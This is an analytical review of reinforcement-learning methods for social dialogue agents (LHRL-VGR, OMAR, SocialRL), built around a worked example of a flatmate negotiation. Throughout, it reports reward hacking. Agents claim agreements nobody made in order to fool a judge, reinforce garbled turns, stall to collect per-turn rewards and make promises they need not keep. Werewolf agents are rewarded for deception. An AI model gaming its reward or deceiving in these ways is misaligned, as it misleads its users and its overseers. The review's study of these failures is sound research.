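Removing the reward for following the strategy left nothing to switch to, but lowered the score by only 0.13 points. Removing the predicted outcome lowered it much more. It also caused the largest drop in the relationship score, probably because no other reward penalises harm to the relationship.

Two other switching rules did worse. Both chose the reward by the type of turn, rewarding goal progress for offers and questions, and strategy-following for social turns (greetings, thanks and apologies). When the agent predicted the type itself, its goal score on the hard scenarios was 7.05, below that of imitation alone. After about 50 training steps it classified every turn as social, which the researchers suspect happened because following the strategy could earn up to 5 points and goal progress at most 1. With fixed labels from GPT-4o, the score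 was 7.18. Different turns may well need different rewards, but both rules also scored below the agent trained without the strategy-following reward, which did not switch at all and scored 7.50.

In the human evaluation, three linguistics graduate students jointly picked the best strategy and the best response for 50 moments in hard conversations. They preferred the agent trained on strategies and utterances together to two versions trained on them one after the other. This supports joint training, but the students didn't compare the agent with AMPO or the imitation model, or judge whether it reached its goals in complete conversations.

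### A shortcut can trigger the goal reward

The experiments don't show whether the agent learned social skills or shortcuts. Wang, Li and colleagues list shortcuts they saw while developing AMPO. Some were crude, such as announcing "100% GOAL completion", while others involved claiming an agreement that nobody had made.

LHRL-VGR is vulnerable to the second kind because the judge scores a remark before the partner can answer. Suppose Ana's progress is 6 and one of her eight replies is "Great, so you're taking Saturday." If the judge believes her and gives that reply a 10, while the other seven stay at 6, the variance is at least 1.75. The switch then selects the goal reward, which gives the false claim the maximum of 1 and the honest replies 0.5. Following the strategy would count only if the judge had not been persuaded by the false claim.

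Using Claude for training and GPT-4o for testing gives some protection, because a trick that fools only Claude wouldn't raise the test score. Letting the partner reply before the judge scores the remark would protect more directly, since the flatmate could then object.

The published examples suggest that the non-repetition reward prevents word-for-word repetition. Without it, two colleagues planning a team event exchange the same pair of remarks from turn 14 to turn 19. With it, they vary their wording but still spend most of the last eight turns thanking each other and promising to send a poll.

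### A question that makes no immediate progress

Rewarding immediate change in progress can undervalue a useful question, such as Ana's about her flatmate's free days. Suppose her progress stands at 2. The question leaves it at 2 and earns 0.5, whereas an immediate offer to swap raises it to 4 and earns 0.625. The offer earns more even if asking first would lead to a better agreement.

The predicted outcome can have too little weight to correct this. Suppose four of Ana's eight strategies are to ask the question and four are to propose a swap at once. The judge predicts a better result from asking, so the question has an advantage of +1 on the strategy's own score and −1 on immediate progress. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, its total advantage is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the swap's is +0.2. Training therefore discourages the question even though the prediction is correct.

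The second step works in the opposite direction. A strategy of asking a question has the highest score of its own, so the agent writes eight versions of the question. None makes immediate progress toward the goal, so the switch rewards the versions that follow the strategy best. The agent gets better at wording the question while becoming less likely to choose it. The switch can protect groundwork from noisy scores, but it can't make the agent more likely to choose groundwork.

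A higher $\alpha$ would help only if the predictions were reliable. The judge is not told the partner's goal when it makes them, although it is told when it scores progress. In Sotopia-RL, scores given without knowledge of the ending brought no improvement. The predictions apparently did help LHRL-VGR, perhaps because comparing eight strategies is easier than rating one remark alone. The penalties for harm may also account for part of the gain.

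Even forecasting whether a conversation will turn hostile is difficult. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025), only generative language models exceeded 70 percent accuracy on this task. *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) reports that generating several continuations and taking the most common outcome gave better forecasts than predicting from the conversation history alone.

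A forecast may also be accurate without helping to choose a strategy, if it mainly reflects how well the conversation is already going. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) proposes testing for this by comparing forecasts made with and without knowledge of the next move. If knowing Ana's strategy doesn't make the forecast of her result more accurate, the forecast is no basis for preferring one strategy to another.

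Several related methods instead reward effects further ahead in the conversation. Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, train agents to give emotional support to a simulated user. They restore the user's state, continue the conversation for up to three turns and reward the change over those turns. In Ana's case, this could be enough to include the swap that her question made possible. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains models to ask useful questions, using a reward that adds an estimate of later value to the information gained immediately.

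*MICA* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) avoids extra simulations by training on complete conversations. A judge tracks how far the user's emotional needs remain unmet, and each reply gets credit for the immediate improvement and for those that follow. On a test of emotional support, this raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 68.9 to 84.2, compared with 78.3 for another algorithm that used the same turn-by-turn rewards. Such a rule would give Ana's question part of the credit for the later agreement, but it would do the same for a remark about the weather made at that point.

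## OMAR: one reward at the end, passed back turn by turn

GELI, SDPO, Sotopia-RL, SAVOIR and LHRL-VGR all need outside evidence about particular remarks, such as a listener's face, a language model's ratings or simulated continuations. OMAR, from February 2026, was meant to do without it. A judge scores only the finished conversation, and the learning algorithm estimates how much each turn contributed. OMAR stands for "One Model, All Roles", because a single model plays every participant and learns from all of them.

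### A model that talks to itself

This arrangement is called conversational self-play. The Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, and *One Model, All Roles* applies the idea to dialogue. In Ana's conversation about the cleaning shift, the same model would receive Ana's role and goal in one prompt and the flatmate's in another. At the end, each character gets its own score, and the model trains on the remarks of both.

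To save computation, all participants speak simultaneously in each round and read each other's remarks in the next. If Ana asks about her flatmate's free days in round 2, he answers in round 3, and she can propose a suitable swap only in round 4. OMAR allows each participant five turns in training, so her flatmate could accept only in his last turn.

OMAR uses PPO rather than GRPO because GRPO would compare the two characters with each other. If Ana scored 9 and her flatmate scored 8, GRPO would encourage all her remarks and discourage all his. It would assign the same advantages if he had scored 2. PPO instead compares each character's score with a forecast of that score.

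### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO's usual way of turning forecasts into credit is generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed it and used it to teach simulated robots to walk. GAE starts from PPO's simple one-step advantage, $\delta_t$, which is the change in the forecast plus any reward on the spot. It then adds the later changes, with weights that shrink at every step:

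$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The new parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, a remark gets credit only for the immediate change in the forecast. At 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the credit is the actual return minus the forecast made before the remark. The table shows both extremes and a value in between for Ana's conversation, with a final score of 9 and no discount ($\gamma = 1$).

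| Remark | Forecast before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about exam | 4 | 1 | 4.33 | 5 |
| Asks about free days | 5 | 1 | 3.7 | 4 |
| Proposes swap | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Thanks him | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A low $\lambda$ relies on accurate forecasts. Suppose the forecast stays at 5 after Ana learns which days are free, because the value function hasn't learned that knowing the free days helps. With $\lambda$ at 0, her question gets no credit, and more conversations won't correct the error unless the forecast improves. With $\lambda$ at 1, the question still gets 4. But its credit would also fall if she later worded her offer badly or her flatmate happened to be in a bad mood. These effects average out only over many conversations.

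Schulman and colleagues point out that a $\lambda$ below 1 distorts the estimates only when the forecasts are inaccurate, but a $\gamma$ below 1 distorts them even when the forecasts are perfect, because it undervalues delayed effects.

### Why one long string is noisy

Ordinary PPO treats a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. If Ana speaks five times and uses 60 tokens each time, PPO treats her tokens as 300 separate steps. It makes a separate forecast for each token, and errors in these forecasts can give neighbouring words quite different credit.

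The length of the sequence also makes $\lambda$ hard to choose. Without decay, the credit for Ana's first word depends on every chance event in the rest of the conversation. Even with a decay of 0.99 per token, only about 9 percent of a surprise at the end gets back to her first remark, 240 tokens earlier, so the credit for that remark depends almost entirely on the forecasts.

Applying the decay per turn reduces the effect of later chance events on the opening while still letting the final score affect it. With a decay of 0.9 per turn, 66 percent of a surprise in the fifth turn reaches the first.

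### First the turns, then the tokens

OMAR therefore estimates advantages twice, first for turns and then for tokens. It adds the judge's score to the last turn and works backwards with GAE, using the forecast at the last token of each turn. It then treats each turn's advantage as a reward at the end of that turn and runs GAE again to spread it over the tokens.

The forecast is read at the end of each turn, so it already reflects Ana's proposal to swap. Suppose it rises from 6 to 8 while she speaks and reaches 9 when her flatmate accepts. Oddly, the swap then gets turn-level credit only for the rise from 8 to 9.

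The rest has to come from the token level. *One Model, All Roles* describes this step in words and a diagram, but *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for a very similar method, used to train models that act on images. The last token receives the turn's advantage, and earlier tokens also receive credit for changes in the forecast during the turn. The next table applies this to Ana's conversation, with a decay of 0.9 between turns and none within them.

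| Remark | Forecast at its start | Forecast at its end | Turn advantage | Advantage of its first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about exam | 4 | 5 | 3.61 | 4.61 |
| Asks about free days | 5 | 6 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Proposes swap | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Thanks him | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The forecast rises by 2 from the end of the question about free days to the end of the next turn. Adding 0.9 times the swap's advantage gives the question an advantage of 2.9. The forecast also rises from 5 to 6 during the question itself, which brings the advantage of its first token to 3.9. These results are close to those of ordinary GAE with the same $\lambda$. OMAR presumably handles the last token as VAGEN does. If it instead treated the swap's advantage of 1 as an ordinary final reward and subtracted the forecast of 8, the last token's advantage would be −7.

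*One Model, All Roles* says that ordinary PPO becomes unstable over many turns, but doesn't report an experiment comparing ordinary PPO with the two-level version. The best evidence for combining the levels comes from other tasks. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on household tasks in a text world and on a simulated web shop. On both, mixing turn-level and token-level credit gave a higher success rate than using either alone. They tested each trained model three times, so the comparison doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

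VETTA also avoids the odd consequence described above. It makes a separate forecast for each turn before the model starts to write, and it shifts the token advantages so that they average zero within each response. The turn-level estimate alone then determines a response's average credit, and the token advantages only vary the credit of individual words around that average.

### Whether groundwork pays

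Passing the final score back gives OMAR an advantage over the single-turn methods. Sotopia-RL's labels and SAVOIR's Shapley values were both higher for an immediate swap, which has an expected score of 8, than for first asking about free days, which has an expected score of 9. With accurate forecasts, PPO correctly ranks asking first above the immediate swap.

But the "turn decay factor" of 0.9 that OMAR uses may undo this. *One Model, All Roles* doesn't specify whether the factor acts as $\lambda$ or as the discount $\gamma$. If it acts as $\lambda$, it does no harm as long as the forecasts are accurate. If it acts as $\gamma$, each additional turn makes the final score worth 10 percent less. Asking first takes one more turn, so the 9 is worth 8.1, barely more than the 8 for the immediate swap. If Ana needed two turns of preparation, the 9 would be worth only 7.3, and training would favour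 the immediate swap.

Forecasts are also hard to learn, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found in mathematics, and in conversation the partner's hidden goal adds to the difficulty. A forecast based only on what Ana can see averages over relaxed and resentful flatmates, as Sotopia-RL's reward model does. Self-play would make this easy to fix, because the training program has both characters' goals and could give both to the value function without giving Ana's model her flatmate's goal.

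### A hundred conversations with the untrained model

For the SOTOPIA experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, also the base model of Sotopia-RL, on about 3,200 samples and tested it on 500. Each sample contained a scenario, the characters' details and up to two opening rounds from an existing conversation. The model continued the conversation until a character reached its goal or left, or the turns ran out. The researchers trained the model first by imitation, then with PPO for one pass through the samples.

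GPT-5 scored each character on all seven SOTOPIA dimensions, and the aggregate score became that character's reward. This reward therefore covers secrets and social rules, which Sotopia-RL's standard reward does not.

Self-play scores are a poor measure of progress when the characters' goals conflict, because a model that gets better at both buying and selling may not score higher in either role. The researchers therefore had the trained model hold 100 conversations with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. They did the same with the Sotopia-RL model, so the two trained models never talked to each other.

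GPT-5-Chat rated OMAR moderately higher than both the untrained model and Sotopia-RL on all five dimensions reported. The researchers left out secrets and financial benefits because every model scored close to zero on them. The secrets result is a little surprising, since the Sotopia-RL model leaked secrets more often than its imitation-trained starting point in Yu and colleagues' tests. Shorter conversations may have given it fewer opportunities to leak them, or the judges may score leaks differently.

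A hundred conversations are enough to detect only fairly large differences. If goal scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.35, so a gap of half a point could easily be due to chance.

The comparison also favours OMAR. Its training and test judges are both versions of GPT-5, while Sotopia-RL was trained on GPT-4o's scores. If the test keeps OMAR's training rules, with simultaneous speech and five turns per speaker, the Sotopia-RL model was also tested in an unfamiliar format and in conversations about half as long as usual.

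### Compromises and promises

The researchers then scored the same models from 0 to 10 on five behaviours that were not in the reward: seeking compromise, persuading, making commitments, expressing empathy and seeking mutual benefit. OMAR's lead was larger on these behaviours than on the original dimensions, especially for compromise. In one example, a seller wants $2.00 a pound for her apples and the buyer wants to pay $1.50. The model offers $1.80 for a bulk order, with delivery included.

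*One Model, All Roles* describes these skills as emerging without direct supervision. The five scores don't supervise the skills directly, but the reward already favours most of these behaviours. The judge gives partial credit for a partly achieved goal, so an offer of $1.80 earns some credit for the goal while protecting the relationship score. The researchers give much the same explanation. The results do show that a model can learn to compromise from final scores, without anyone labelling compromises.

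The commitments are harder to interpret. In another example, one character wants fried chicken and the other is trying to eat healthily. The model suggests fried chicken tonight and promises a salad bar tomorrow. In SOTOPIA, the judge scores the promise when the conversation ends, and the model never has to keep it. Ana's model could likewise learn to offer two shifts next month in exchange for one on Saturday, because it would not have to honor the offer. A test in which the same characters meet again would show whether the model keeps its promises.

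### Werewolf, where the outcome needs no judge

The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to play Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the villagers try to identify them and vote them out. The training games came from *Multi-agent KTO*, an earlier project that trained models to play Werewolf. Without needing a language model to decide who had won, the researchers gave each player on the winning side a reward of 1 and each loser 0, with a deduction of a quarter for those eliminated early.

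With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 percent. The researchers also compared players who survived with players who were voted out:

| Behaviour | Survivors | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolves conceal their identity | 59% | 35% |
| Werewolves steer votes towards villagers | 43% | 26% |
| Werewolves support each other | 41% | 32% |
| Villagers protect players with special powers | 32% | 14% |
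| Villagers recognise deception | 51% | 34% |

These differences suggest which behaviours help a player survive, but not whether training produced them, because the table doesn't compare the model before and after training. Much of what the werewolves do well is deception, which the game rewards but most other settings should not. Unlike OMAR, *Multi-agent KTO* tests its model against people, and the model won 60 percent of its games against expert players.

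### Bad turns in games that end well

*One Model, All Roles* reports that both Qwen models often repeated the game's instructions, copied other players' remarks, mixed several languages or broke the required format. When the conversation ended well, these turns received positive advantages along with the good ones, so training reinforced them. The researchers call this reward hacking.

This collapse differs from fooling a judge. In Werewolf, the reward was the true result of the game, yet the problem was worse there because one side always wins. If every player recites the instructions, the winners still get their reward, so the average reward gives little sign that the conversation has collapsed. A useless remark that doesn't affect the result gains credit in some games and loses it in others, so the final reward doesn't steadily push the model back towards sensible language.

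The researchers took three measures:

- Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated good conversations. For Werewolf, these included games by human experts.
- During training, GPT-5 checked every turn. The turn had to sound natural for a player, show at least some reasoning, follow the format and avoid faults such as repetition and mixed languages. If it failed, its turn-level reward became zero, even if the conversation ended well.
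- They stopped training when hacking became severe, when a large share of turns failed the check, or when the model's choice of words kept becoming more random.

They used the last measure to monitor the problem, since they could not rely on the reward. They write that without the three measures, training easily failed and produced "little meaningful results". They don't report how many turns failed the check or what happened when they removed only one measure, so the effect of the filter alone is unknown. They still consider reward hacking a central unsolved problem.

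Suppose Ana's question about free days has a turn advantage of 2.9 but is half in English and half in Chinese. The filter sets this to 0, so training neither reinforces the turn for the agreement that followed nor discourages it for mixing languages. If the conversation had gone badly and the turn's advantage had been −2, the filter would have raised it to 0, removing the penalty. A fixed negative reward for turns that fail the filter would discourage them in both cases.

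### Seven dimensions and no view of the middle

The filter checks for qualities that the SOTOPIA reward already covered, so including them in the final score evidently wasn't enough. Believability is one of the seven dimensions, and SOTOPIA instructs human raters to look for characters who repeat others' words without good reason.

A simple calculation suggests why. If one garbled turn lowers a conversation's believability from 9 to 6, the average of the seven dimensions falls by only 0.43, and a higher goal score can make up for that. The algorithm also receives only one number for the whole conversation, so it may penalize the four sensible turns along with the garbled one, even though scoring more dimensions helps the judge notice what went wrong.

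The VAGEN experiments point to the same weakness. When Wang and colleagues used two-level advantage estimation without their additional reward for accurate reasoning, the gains were inconsistent, and training could become unstable where intermediate rewards were sparse or inaccurate. Agents trained with the two-level method were also particularly prone to giving generic answers that satisfied the judge. OMAR's basic design is an example of the sparse case because it gives only one reward, at the end. In practice, the OMAR researchers added a verdict on each turn, which brought back some of the utterance-level judgement the method was meant to avoid. SocialRL goes further by combining PPO with detailed scores for every turn.

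OMAR's filter also mainly checks form. Ana's threat to tell the landlord about the unpaid bill would pass because it is natural, well reasoned and in one language, and a promise she never has to keep would pass too. The final score is the only protection against either, and GPT-5 produces both that score and the filter's decisions.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows that a judge's score can rise without any gain in correctness. In its self-play experiment, a 12-billion-parameter model answered school math problems and was trained on its own verdicts about its answers. In three of five runs, the share of answers it accepted rose from about 65 percent to between 81 and 86 percent, while the share that was correct stayed near 24 percent. A different model judged two of these runs, and its rate of accepting wrong answers rose from 35 percent to more than 60 percent. Acceptance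 stayed in line with correctness when the reward came from a verifier that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer.

A conversation has no answer key that would reveal such a gap. Yu and colleagues at least tried other judges, other partners and human raters, whereas *One Model, All Roles* uses GPT-5-Chat for all its SOTOPIA evaluations. Human ratings of the 100 conversations would show whether the model's compromises are as good as their scores indicate.

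## SocialRL: six scores per turn and a learned forecast of the outcome

SocialRL, which Wang and colleagues released in September 2026, scores every turn, whereas OMAR only checks turns for faults. A reward model rates each of the agent's turns on six qualities, a judge decides at the end whether the agent reached its goal, and PPO passes both kinds of reward back to earlier turns. The trained agents reached their goals more often in most tests. However, SocialRL adds up its scores, so it also rewards an agent for talking longer.

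### Criteria written for each remark

The reward model is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open language model. It reads the scenario, both characters' profiles, the agent's goal, the conversation so far and the new remark, but not the partner's goal. For each of six dimensions, it then writes two to four criteria that the remark can pass or fail:

- Goal advancement: the remark moves the character towards its own goal.
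- Strategic positioning: the tactic suits the situation, whether that means holding firm, softening or asking for key information.
- Relational attunement: the remark respects the partner's feelings and dignity.
- Persona consistency: it fits the character's profile and way of speaking.
- Contextual coherence: it follows from the conversation without contradiction or repetition.
- Turn quality: it is concise and natural, and neither stalls nor closes too early.

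A remark's score on each dimension is the share of that dimension's criteria it passes. Wang and colleagues consider these pass-or-fail judgments more stable and easier to inspect than ratings on an abstract scale.

The same model also sets the weights of the six scores. It starts from default weights and uses the context to determine whether the conversation is in its early, middle or late stage. Coherence, persona and rapport should count most in the early stage, and goal advancement and strategy should count most in the middle. In the late stage, the weights should balance a good conclusion with the relationship. The weights add up to 1, and none can exceed 0.5.

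The table shows the scores for Ana's question about her flatmate's free days. The verdicts are invented, and the weights come from a fixed middle-stage schedule that Wang and colleagues used in one comparison.

| Dimension | Criteria passed | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal advancement | 1 of 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Strategic positioning | 3 of 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Relational attunement | 2 of 3 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
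| Persona consistency | 2 of 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Contextual coherence | 2 of 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Turn quality | 1 of 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The total is 0.78. SocialRL multiplies this process score by 0.3 and adds the outcome, with a weight of 1, at the final turn $T$:

$$\tilde R_t = \begin{cases} 0.3\,R_{\text{process},t} & \text{if } t < T\\ 0.3\,R_{\text{process},t} + R_{\text{outcome}} & \text{if } t = T\end{cases}$$

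Ana's question therefore earns an immediate reward of 0.235. Suppose her swap then scores 0.9, her thanks score 0.8 and the outcome counts as a success, worth 1. With SocialRL's discount of 0.95 per turn, the return from the question onward is 0.235 + 0.95 × 0.27 + 0.9025 × 1.24 = 1.61. If the value function had forecast 1.3, the return is 0.31 higher than expected. The question earns credit both because asking for key information counts as good strategy and because the later agreement raises its return. LHRL-VGR's reward for immediate progress did not include the second benefit.

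PPO treats the whole remark as one action and makes its forecast before the agent speaks. *Turn-PPO* (2025) does the same, reading the forecast at the last token of the incoming message. This avoids splitting credit for the swap across two levels, as OMAR oddly does. It also makes PPO's 20 percent limit on policy changes much stricter, because the limit applies to the probability of the whole remark. In a 30-token remark, raising each token's probability by about 0.6 percent reaches the limit.

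One weakness is that the reward model generates the criteria and weights after reading the remark. Two alternative remarks may therefore get different weights and criteria of different difficulty. Suppose a warm remark fails on goal advancement, passes half the criteria for strategy and passes everything else. It scores 0.70 with the middle-stage weights above and 0.85 with the early-stage weights from the same schedule, so an agent could learn to raise its score by sounding as if the conversation had just begun.

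### Being paid by the turn

An extra reward that guides an agent towards its real objective is called a shaping reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. It is safe if it equals the change in some function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

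A potential could be an estimate of how well Ana's conversation stands. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, so over a whole conversation nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential must also be zero whenever a conversation ends. The added rewards then sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same even if the potential is a poor estimate. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no policy can raise this sum by revisiting the same states, though individual remarks can still earn positive amounts. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other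 kind of added reward may make a worse policy the best one.

SocialRL's process scores rate each remark itself and are never negative, so they don't cancel out. Suppose Ana's swap succeeds with probability 0.9 if she first asks which days are free, and 0.8 if she doesn't. Suppose also that the conversation ends with her flatmate's answer. The question scores 0.78, the swap 0.9 and a remark about the weather 0.5. The last column instead uses a potential that starts at 0.3.

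| What Ana does | Outcome only | Process scores added | Potential added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about free days, then proposes the swap | 0.86 | 1.35 | 0.56 |
| Proposes the swap at once | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| Mentions the weather, then proposes the swap | 0.76 | 1.17 | 0.46 |

With the process scores, the question correctly stays in first place, but the weather remark moves above the immediate proposal. The potential lowers all three totals by 0.3, so their order doesn't change.

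A long conversation that fails can even have a higher return than a short one that succeeds. If every remark scores 0.8, succeeding after four remarks has a return of 1.75, while failing after ten has a return of 1.93. Lowering the process weight from 0.3 to 0.2 would reverse this comparison, but mentioning the weather before the swap would still increase the return. The stage weights don't help because they add up to 1 at every stage, so they barely change the reward for an extra turn.

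In training, a conversation may end early once the agent reaches its goal. This stops the agent from collecting rewards for exchanging thanks afterwards, but it also means that success ends the rewards. If the flatmate will be just as willing a turn later, waiting reduces Ana's reward of 1.27 for a successful swap by 5 percent, or about 0.06. Any remark that scores more than 0.21 makes up for that. The criteria for turn quality are supposed to penalise stalling, but a remark that fails every criterion for goal, strategy and turn quality can still score 0.5. The maximum number of turns limits how much the agent can gain by stalling.

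Some of the departure from the outcome reward is deliberate, because Wang and colleagues value tact and coherence in agents for their own sake, and the outcome reward doesn't ensure them. Under the theory, the only problem is rewarding these qualities again with every additional remark.

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) observed the effect in dialogue. They trained a teacher model to talk to simulated students whose preferred way of learning was hidden. After each turn, a classifier predicted the preference from the conversation. The teacher learned to prolong conversations when it was rewarded for the prediction's accuracy at every turn, but not when it was rewarded only for the improvement in log accuracy since the previous turn. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, preferred the conversations trained with the improvement reward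 for overall quality in 81 percent of comparisons. The reward formulas leave out the discount and don't set the final potential to zero, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but rewarding improvement still removed most of the incentive to keep talking.

Wang and colleagues say that conversations typically lasted 10 to 20 turns, but they don't compare lengths before and after training. The agents reached their goals more often after training, so they can't have learned only to chat.

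Averaging the scores over a conversation could let the model exploit the reward in other ways. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested two such averages in mathematics. When the share of correct steps made up 40 percent of the reward, the model padded its solutions with trivial steps. When each step's reward was divided by the number of steps, the model wrote the whole solution as one step. A safer change to SocialRL would be to have the reward model rate the state of the conversation before and after each remark, reward the difference, and set the rating to zero at the end. The ratings could change during training, since *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee still holds for potentials that change over time.

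### One average for different situations

Wang and colleagues chose PPO over GRPO because conversations can be in very different situations at the same turn number. PPO compares the return with a forecast for that situation. Their multi-turn version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward per turn, $\mu$, from every reward, then discounts and sums the differences. At turn $m$, this is the same as subtracting $\mu D_m$ from the return, where $D_m$ is the discounted number of turns left.

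Suppose two of Ana's conversations have reached her third remark. In one, the flatmate is cheerful and the expected return is 1.6. In the other he is annoyed, and it is 0.4. If GRPO subtracts 1.0 in both cases, a perfectly ordinary remark gets +0.6 in the first and −0.6 in the second. These errors cancel over many conversations, because GRPO subtracts the same amount whichever remark Ana chooses, but they make each learning step noisier. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the extra variance is approximately

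$$\Delta = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert U_m\rVert^2\,\big(V(s_{m-1}) - \mu D_m\big)^2\Big]$$

where $U_m$ is the change to the model's parameters that would make remark $m$ more probable. In the example, the squared difference in brackets is 0.36 for both conversations. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also argues that GRPO suits single answers better than multi-turn tasks, but describes the mismatch as a growing bias. That is true of the advantage at an individual turn. The average direction of learning stays correct under the assumptions that Wang and colleagues make.

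Those assumptions are fairly strong:

- PPO's forecasts are perfect, with $\lambda$ at 1 and no limit on policy changes. In training, the forecasts were learned, $\lambda$ was 0.95 and the limit applied.
- GRPO's groups are large. SocialRL sampled four conversations per scenario.
- Learning signals from different turns are uncorrelated, and the size of $U_m$ is unrelated to whether a remark turned out better than expected.
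- Every conversation has the same number of turns.

Inaccurate forecasts add noise to PPO too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO would do better if this noise exceeded $\Delta$, but they measured neither.

The assumption of equal length matters most because training conversations can end early. If Ana's four remarks earn 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 and 1.24, GRPO subtracts the average of 0.49, so an ordinary remark counts as −0.25. One more such remark lowers the total under GRPO but raises the return under PPO, so the two algorithms push conversation length in opposite directions. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports an extreme case from mathematics, in which subtracting an average at every step taught a model to write its whole answer as a single step.

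The experiment used both algorithms to train Qwen2.5-7B with the same rewards, and GPT-5.5 played the partner in the tests. The agent trained with PPO reached its goal in 63.3 percent of conversations, and the one trained with GRPO in 53.4 percent. The 9.9-point gap is good evidence that PPO worked better in this set-up, but some of it may come from how the two algorithms treat length rather than from lower variance.

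### Dense scores and forecasts together

The next table combines that comparison with the tests of SocialRL's components. All results are from the 259 test scenarios built from SOTOPIA-π. A judge decided whether the agent reached its goal and scored the change in the partner's attitude on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Goal reached | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 0.458 |
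| Behaviour cloning | 57.9% | 0.437 |
| PPO, outcome reward only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| GRPO, all rewards | 53.4% | 0.436 |
| SocialRL (PPO, all rewards) | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Without goal advancement | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Without strategic positioning | 56.1% | 0.479 |
| Without relational attunement | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Without persona consistency | 62.0% | 0.456 |
| Without contextual coherence | 62.6% | 0.472 |
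| Without turn quality | 63.1% | 0.481 |
| Equal weights | 58.7% | 0.472 |
| Fixed weights for each stage | 60.4% | 0.487 |
| One constant set of weights | 60.9% | 0.468 |

PPO with process scores gained almost 11 points over the untrained model, while PPO without them and GRPO with them each gained less than one. A plausible reason is that a single yes-or-no outcome gives the value function too little to learn from, and that dense scores are of limited use if the algorithm can't separate the effect of a good remark from that of a conversation that was already going well.

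Removing relational attunement reduced goal achievement by only 1.5 points, but it lowered the relationship score below that of the untrained model. Rewarding several dimensions is supposed to prevent such neglect of the relationship, and including relational attunement does seem to prevent it. Goal advancement and strategic positioning mattered most for reaching the goal. The other three dimensions affected goal achievement so little that the differences could be chance variation between training runs.

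The schedule with fixed weights for each stage reached the goal slightly less often than one constant set of weights, which weakens the case for stage-dependent weights. Wang and colleagues count this schedule among the fixed alternatives, although its weights change from stage to stage. Any benefit therefore seems to come from letting the reward model adjust the weights to each remark. The schedule also implements their own idea poorly. The late stage is supposed to balance goal advancement and strategy with relational attunement, but the schedule gives the first two together 55 percent of the weight and relational attunement only 10 percent.

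### Four trained models and four partners

Wang and colleagues trained four small models and tested each with four partners. The table shows how often the agent reached its goal before and after training.

| Trained model | With Qwen2.5-7B | With Qwen3-8B | With Qwen3.5-35B | With GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5 → 43.3% | 38.4 → 45.8% | 44.6 → 56.7% | 52.5 → 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.2 → 47.7% | 44.2 → 48.1% | 55.0 → 61.0% | 60.9 → 62.2% |
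| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.3 → 50.2% | 47.1 → 54.3% | 55.0 → 63.6% | 63.2 → 70.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 22.0 → 42.4% | 30.3 → 48.0% | 32.1 → 58.6% | 37.6 → 60.3% |

Every combination improved. With the Qwen2.5-7B agent, SocialRL averaged 52.3 percent over the four partners, compared with 48.6 percent for a rerun of Sotopia-RL. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the average was 69.0 percent.

All four agents gained most with Qwen3.5-35B as partner. This is apparently the same model that scored their remarks during training, so they may have learned to say what works on that model in particular. They also gained with the other partners, so this can't explain all of the improvement.

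The headline average gain of 9.2 points across four benchmarks also depends heavily on Gemma, the smallest and initially weakest model. Without Gemma, the average gain is 6.4 points. Both figures combine success rates with scores on SOTOPIA's ten-point scale, counting each SOTOPIA point as ten percentage points.

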